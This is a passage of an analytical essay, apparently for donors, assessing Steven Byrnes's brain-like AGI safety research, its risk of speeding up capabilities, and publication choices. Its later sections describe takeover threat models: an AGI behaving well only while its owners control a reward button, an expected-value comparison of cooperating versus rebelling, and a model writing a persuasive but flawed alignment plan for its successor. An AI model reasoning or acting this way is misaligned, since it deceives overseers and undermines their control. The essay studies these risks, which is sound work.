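Progress so far doesn't refute his view, because he hasn't said what would. His remarks about mathematics come closest to a test. He estimates that mathematicians took about 200 years to get from the beginnings of number theory to the Langlands program, a set of deep, connected ideas that takes years to learn. AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72 hours. But he thinks mathematicians with the right background can understand the unit distance result quickly, because it relies on concepts they already have.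 If language models created a field that experts needed years to learn, that would be strong evidence against his view.

Byrnes said in 2023 that he was keeping some of his reasons private because, if they were right, they could help people build dangerous AI sooner. This may be responsible, but it means donors can't evaluate those reasons. One reader said that language models may well never reach AGI, but that it is unlikely anyone can know this today. A donor who agrees can still fund research on brain-like AGI as insurance, without relying on Byrnes's confidence.

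Byrnes thinks far more work should go into the risk that language models cause human extinction, and in August 2026 he published a post on how their training can make them misaligned. But he considers brain-like AGI an even more likely and more neglected danger.

### Herd's alternative

Herd spent 23 years in Randall O'Reilly's laboratory, building models of how people pay attention, remember and make decisions. He thinks there is a 50–90% chance that the first AI able to take control from humans will be a language model with added human abilities. It would have lasting memory, detect its own uncertainty and mistakes, make plans and manage its thoughts. With these abilities, it could pursue a goal for a long time without help.

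Herd expects developers to align such systems mostly as they align models today, with some extra checks. For example, a separate copy of the model could review each plan before the system acted on it. But lasting memory would make alignment harder, because a system that kept learning could reinterpret its goals, and its good behaviour at release might not continue. Byrnes has the same worry about brain-like AGI. Herd tries to predict these systems in enough detail to find where their alignment would fail, and then looks for fixes easy enough for developers in a hurry to use.

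His forecasting record is mixed. In 2023 he expected developers to build capable agents by surrounding language models with software for memory and planning. Early attempts such as AutoGPT didn't quickly become useful, and he admits he was largely wrong about the speed and order of progress. But coding assistants now keep notes and lists of goals much as he described.

Herd's estimate doesn't rule out funding Byrnes's work. Even if language models have a 90% chance of reaching AGI first, other approaches share the remaining 10%. If brain-like AGI accounted for a fifth of that, it would get $3 million a year under the simple funding model, which is still more than Byrnes thinks it gets.

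Herd also responds to people who would leave the problem of brain-like AGI to future AIs. He worries that a language model could write a sloppy plan for aligning its successor and convince people that the plan would work. If the successor were brain-like, the people checking the plan would need to understand brain-like AGI already.

### Language models that learn from reward

The two routes may also be converging. Developers now reward language models for work that a computer can verify, such as a program that passes its tests. In 2016, Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake, with reinforcement learning as only the cherry on top. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* cites this comparison and says that, for agents, reinforcement learning may now account for a larger share of computing power than the comparison implies. If this continues, research on reward functions could help with language models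 too.

Byrnes himself gives a reason not to push this too far. He argues that language models still owe most of their abilities to imitating people, and one way he measures this is in bits:

bits = log₂(chance of success after training ÷ chance before)

In his made-up example, imitation raises the chance of completing a task from one in 10¹⁰⁰ to one in a thousand, a gain of 322 bits. Rewards then raise it to 90%, a gain of only 10 bits.

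Those 10 bits can still decide whether a system is dangerous. Byrnes considers a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model with a 10% chance of getting each step right would solve it one time in 10²⁰. If rewards raised that chance to 95%, the model would solve it about 36% of the time. A reader made a similar point about goals, which may take up very little room in a model but matter enormously for safety. Facts such as what a particular bakery sells also take up room but have nothing to do with safety.

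*RL in Name Only* questions whether this training is really reinforcement learning. In the usual formulation, the model's situation at each step is just the text so far, so its choice of word completely determines the next situation. The paper argues that a problem this simple hardly needs reinforcement learning methods. The criticism seems weaker for an agent that runs programs or searches the web, since the results come from outside the agent and it can't always predict them.

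Byrnes's work on reward function design would probably transfer to language models better than his other projects. He believes that language models get some of their niceness from imitating people, and that training them with rewards dilutes it. He finds it worrying that a relatively small contribution from rewards already causes obvious problems. His compassion circuit would be harder to transfer because it relies on Thought Assessors, which have no obvious equivalent in language models.

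Convergence could also make donations less necessary, because developers have more reason to fund reward research themselves as their language-model agents learn more from reward.

### Can anyone make an algorithm safe before it exists?

Even people who expect brain-like AGI to come first may think it is too early to work on its safety, because researchers could spend ten years on safeguards for a design that nobody builds. Byrnes believes the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software, and small details of it could decide whether a safeguard works. His defence of rewarding an agent for its thoughts, for example, assumes that the agent stores beliefs and desires separately.

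In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, Byrnes says that people can work today on the open problem of making powerful reinforcement learning systems safe. Existing agents are good enough for studying how agents exploit badly written rewards, but much less useful for studying kindness.

Researchers can study the human brain's drives without waiting for an AGI, which is a good reply to the objection for the neuroscience projects. But Byrnes has found alignment much harder than neuroscience, partly because neuroscientists have already collected plenty of evidence, while nobody has a brain-like AGI to experiment on. His experience therefore supports the objection for alignment work.

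He also argues that what a reward function contains is more or less independent of how a brain learns from it. If so, researchers could design the reward function before anyone understands the learning algorithm. But the two are only partly independent in his own theory, because his compassion circuit works only if certain predictors stop learning at the right moment and attention shifts in the right way. Programmers would need to control both.

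The projects differ in how much they depend on brain-like AGI coming first and on knowing its algorithm:

| Project | Would it help if language models came first? | What can researchers do now? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the brain theory | Hardly | Review evidence that already exists |
| Reverse-engineer human social instincts | A little, as a source of ideas about rewards | Develop theories and test them in animals |
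| Human-legible world-model | Perhaps, since other safety researchers want one too | Build it |
| Secure sandbox | Yes | Build it and try to break out of it |
| Reward function design | Yes, for agents that learn from reward | Test ideas on small agents |
| Concept extrapolation | Probably, since any AI can meet strange new cases | Test partial solutions on existing models |
| Prove what learned concepts mean | Perhaps, if the proofs apply to other networks | Work on the mathematics |
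| Solve the whole problem | Only the parts about strategy | Write plans and look for gaps |

A donor who takes both objections seriously would start with sandboxes and reward function design. Research on social instincts is riskier, because much of it would lose its purpose if language models reached AGI first. But most of that research needs only salaries, so a donor could support a few more people for several years and lose little if it didn't pan out.

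## Whether the research could speed up dangerous AI or go unused

Funding a few more researchers to study social instincts could do harm as well as waste money. Explaining how the brain works may also help people build brain-like AGI, and if it arrives before anyone can make it safe, the donation will have made things worse. At the end of 2025, Byrnes remarked that practically everyone in AGI safety, himself included, thinks many of the others have projects that would do harm if they succeeded.

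### Studying drives without explaining the cortex

Byrnes's defence of his own work is that safety and capability depend on different parts of the brain:

1. The Learning Subsystem, above all the cortex, runs the algorithm that makes people intelligent. Once somebody understands it, others will start building superhuman AGI almost immediately.
2. The Steering Subsystem contains the innate drives, including those behind compassion and norm-following.
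3. Researchers can study the drives separately, because they come from many small, specialised circuits and not from the cortex's algorithm.
4. Nobody has to understand social instincts to build a powerful AGI, so its builders won't work them out along the way. Someone has to do it on purpose.
5. It would therefore be best to understand the drives first and the cortex much later.

The fourth step distinguishes this argument from one that Byrnes has complained about for years. In that argument, a researcher discovers and publishes something that alignment requires, without noticing that AGI requires it too. Someone else would have published it before AGI arrived anyway, so the researcher has mostly brought AGI closer.

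Byrnes's theory contains exceptions to the fourth step. He expects developers to need a curiosity drive, so an explanation of how the brainstem rewards curiosity could help them build a more capable AGI. The compassion and spite circuit he proposes also depends on details of how the Learning Subsystem works. The separation is therefore only partial, and it is weakest where the two subsystems interact.

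Neuroscientists are mostly working in the order he fears. He wrote in 2023 that almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum rather than the Steering Subsystem. He says the Steering Subsystem has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that researchers carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

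### What a whole-brain map would give away

Brain maps could speed up research on the hypothalamus, but a whole-brain map also covers the cortex. Byrnes argued in 2023 that better mapping would still be good for safety. A wiring diagram of the cortex mainly shows what the animal has learned, and gives only indirect evidence of its learning rule.

In the sweater example, suppose a map showed that the value of being on the stairs was 8.75. Three trips with a learning rate of one half would produce that number, but so would one trip with a learning rate of seven eighths, so nobody could tell from the number alone which had happened.

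Byrnes also thinks another map of the cortex would add little to what scientists have already published. They have studied the deep regions much less.

This argument is good for a single map but weaker for a mapping programme. Scientists can't map the same brain twice, because they have to cut it up, but they could compare young animals with old ones, or trained animals with untrained ones. In the sweater example, seeing 5, then 7.5, then 8.75 would reveal the learning rule. The cheaper microscopes and software would also work on any piece of cortex.

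In 2026, a critic made a broader case against whole brain emulation, which is running a person's mind as a computer program. The critic thinks a finished emulation could help a great deal, because it would have human values and might find a way to protect people from other AI. But researchers would have to produce partial copies first, and someone else could take a partial copy of the cortex, enlarge it and train it for their own purposes. The critic therefore thinks solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad.

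If researchers used machine learning to fill the gaps in a copy of a human brain, they might make the copy worse. Training a replacement part that works is much easier than training one that does what the human brain does, so the copy could become more capable without becoming more human.

Byrnes largely agrees with this about projects that aim to emulate whole people. He still defends mapping, and doubts that anyone could run a brain they didn't understand. The fastest modern computer, he says, couldn't run the 1972 game Pong in real time if it had to simulate every transistor in the original machine. He worries about an explanation of how a brain works out something new, and much less about a copy of what an animal already knows, since language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge.

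The critic has some sympathy for mapping on its own, but thinks publishing a connectome would probably make partial copies significantly easier to build.

### How much delay is an insight worth?

The two also disagree about what to give up. With admittedly rough numbers, the critic said that cutting a 30-year pause to 28 years would not be worth a 0.1% better chance of solving alignment within ten years. A simple test for a project is:

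gain in the chance of solving alignment > years lost × value of a year

Suppose each extra year of preparation improves the chance of a good outcome by 0.2 percentage points. Losing two years then lowers that chance by 0.4 points, four times the critic's gain. If the project brought AGI forward by only one month, the loss would be less than 0.02 points, and the same gain would easily outweigh it. Nobody knows whether a brain map would bring AGI forward by closer to two years or one month.

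The critic distrusts anyone's estimate of this tradeoff, because people have often promised that their work would make AI much safer while speeding it up only a little, and funders failed to foresee the bad results. They compare the situation to a used-car lot that probably contains a good deal, although no buyer can tell which car it is. Byrnes replies that people still have to examine each argument, since earlier false prophecies of doom don't prove that the next one is false. He wants the risk of acceleration to count heavily against research without automatically ruling it out.

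The critic hopes treaties, academic norms and social stigma could delay AGI considerably. Byrnes expects such efforts to fail and would rather start projects that take a long time now. He hopes for a basic human connectome around 2040, or 2050 if money is short. In 2023 he had hoped for one in the 2030s, but a software engineer at a Princeton laboratory that helped map a fly's brain told him this was too optimistic. The engineer expected other kinds of AGI to arrive well before brain emulations. If so, the maps might come too late to do much harm or good.

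The NeuroAI roadmap's proposals differ in how well they pass Byrnes's test. A digital twin of the visual cortex copies what an animal has learned, so his argument about maps applies to it fairly well. Better cognitive architectures fail the test because AGI builders want a working account of how people plan and reason. Detailed simulations that include the cortex's learning rules also fail.

### Could the safe research be useless?

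The critic accepts that research on reward functions is probably safe and thinks somebody should do it, but expects it to fail, partly because it is safe. The critic argues that nobody can understand what values are without understanding how intelligence works, including reflective stability, which is whether a mind keeps its values as it thinks about them and changes itself. Researchers who avoid studying how intelligence works because it is dangerous would therefore miss what they need to understand values.

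Byrnes answers that if superintelligence were impossible, people would pass the world on to their children without knowing what those children would decide, and wouldn't call that a failure to solve reflective stability. Likewise, he wants an AGI with a good disposition but doesn't expect to predict where its thinking will lead. The critic replies that children have human values because they are human, while an AGI's designers have to create its values from scratch.

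I think the critic is right that the drives can't be the whole solution. Whether sympathy would survive in a mind much more powerful than ours depends on how that mind learns and thinks. But someone who understood this would still need to know which drives to start with, and could use what Byrnes had found.

### What to publish

Byrnes's defence implies that researchers deciding whether to publish a result should ask whether people would have to discover it anyway to build AGI. I would also ask whether the result would help them build it, because a result can speed up the work without being necessary for it.

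| Result | Would AGI builders need it? | Would it help them? | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cells make isolation unpleasant | No | Hardly | Yes |
| What makes a friend's happiness rewarding | No | A little, if it explains how predictors learn | Yes, perhaps without those details |
| How the brainstem rewards curiosity | Probably | Yes | Only after outside review |
| How the cortex learns to plan months ahead | Yes | Very much | No |

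The people doing the research shouldn't be the only ones to answer these questions. Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who does the most dangerous kind of AI research describes it in terms associated with safety, such as "robustness" or "controllability". He thinks they are generally sincere. His example is a researcher who went from a university to a safety training programme and then to a nominally safety-focused non-profit, where the researcher resumed the kind of work Byrnes had objected to.

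Byrnes publishes his work on social instincts and reward functions but withholds some of his reasons for doubting language models. The critic co-wrote a paper on logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner can assign probabilities to unproven mathematical claims, and now thinks publishing it was probably a mistake.

Byrnes's funder, Astera, favours openness. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) promised the effort over $1 billion over the next decade. He wrote that progress on AGI is better served by work spread across the field "than by locking insights away", and he mentioned no exception for dangerous results. Astera's *Neuro-AI* says its teams don't need to publish, but presents this as a freedom for researchers, not a safety rule.

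That money is about $100 million a year, more than 60 times Byrnes's upper estimate of global spending on technical alignment for anything except language models. Much of it will go to the learning side, where Astera wants to know how an agent connects a reward with the actions that earned it, and how studying the neocortex could help engineers build systems that learn from little data. Astera (2025) also launched a neuroscience programme with more than $600 million over ten years, led by Doris Tsao, who studies how brains recognise faces and objects. The two teams will work closely together because Astera sees understanding intelligence and engineering it as "one endeavor", though Byrnes would much rather keep them apart.

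Astera isn't the only group working on brain-like AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), Flourish wants to build brain-inspired models that use much less power than language models. With so much money going directly into brain-like AI, a few safety researchers will probably add little to what is known about how to build it. But these groups also have the staff and computers to exploit any useful detail the safety researchers accidentally reveal.

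### A button that makes trillions

A good reward function could also go unused. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes describes a bad one that companies might find very profitable. The programmers connect the reward function to a physical button on a wall, and then get the AGI hooked on it:

1. They let the AGI learn about the world in a sandbox.
2. They turn off its other drives, or make them much weaker than the button.
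3. They press the button a few times while the AGI watches on video, so it comes to want the button pressed.
4. They offer to press it again in return for work, and keep their promises so that the AGI trusts them.

The owner could then give the AGI $100,000 and promise to press the button if the AGI turns the money into $1 billion. The owner would wait a year before pressing it so that lawyers and accountants could check for crimes. The AGI would care only about the button, but as long as it couldn't seize the button or manipulate its owner, it would do best by earning the money in a way the owner accepted.

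Byrnes thinks people could make trillions of dollars this way until the AGI became able to take over. Companies would therefore have no immediate commercial reason to do the most important alignment work, which is giving a much more powerful AGI good motives.

A reader doubted that the button would work so neatly, since drug addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes replied that addicts have other desires that compete with the drug, and that the AGI's programmers would have removed any such desires from the AGI. If the reader is right and the AGI develops strange goals early, companies would have a commercial reason to look for something better.

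Better security could make the profitable period longer. Byrnes discusses a scheme by Nick Bostrom in which the AI wants secret numbers that its owners hand out one at a time. The first number gives it 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have. Suppose cooperating has a 99% chance of earning that number, while rebelling has a 98% chance of getting everything and otherwise gets nothing:

- cooperating: at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801
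- rebelling: 0.98 × 1 = 0.98

The AI only barely chooses to cooperate, and it would rebel if it thought there was a 3% chance that its owners would break their promise. Byrnes considers secret numbers only slightly better than a button on a wall.

The owner could also ask the AGI for a better alignment plan. But it might produce one that was convincing but wrong, and a second AGI asked to criticise the plan would have the same interest in controlling the buttons.

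### From a paper to a developer's code

Byrnes hopes that developers will turn to the research literature when their usual debugging loop stops working. His button example shows why they might not. An AGI that wants the button pressed has every reason to behave well while its owner controls the button, so the developers would see little to debug, and the first fault they noticed might be the takeover. They would have to be persuaded by argument to consult the research while their product was still working.

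Several people told Byrnes they wanted to cite his series but couldn't put blog posts in a bibliography, so in 2025 he released it as a 200-page PDF on a preprint server. That makes the ideas easier to cite, but developers will also need code for the reward function, and nobody has written it yet.

Byrnes's research may reach AGI developers most directly through Astera, which supports both him and Dileep George's AGI team. McCaleb says he wants AGI to be safe, and suggests that principles from biology could lead to systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". His announcement describes how neuroscience will inform the engineering, but doesn't mention the innate social drives that Byrnes studies.

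### Would a rival win anyway?

Developers who believed all of this might still reject a safer design if it slowed them down, because a less careful rival could overtake them. Changing what an agent wants needn't make it learn more slowly, but training social drives could take extra time. If that training required 30 weeks of live conversation, it would outlast a six-month lead over the nearest rival, so developers would need to run several copies of the agent at once to finish sooner.

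Some safe motives would make an AGI less profitable, even if developers could instil them quickly. The truth-seeking AGI that Byrnes prefers would only give advice, while a rival's button-driven AGI could run businesses. A company that depended on revenue would struggle to justify building the truth-seeking one. A government or a wealthy donor could pay for it, but would still have to reach AGI before its rivals.

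Some safer designs could therefore be adopted despite competition, especially those that are ready early and easy to add. Researchers could help by estimating how much time and computing a developer would need for each proposal, with the time given in weeks. Laws might also make careless rivals adopt a safer reward function once a tested one existed. But Byrnes doubts that regulators could reach the people who experiment with small models and post their code online, and he expects some of the most dangerous discoveries to come from these people.
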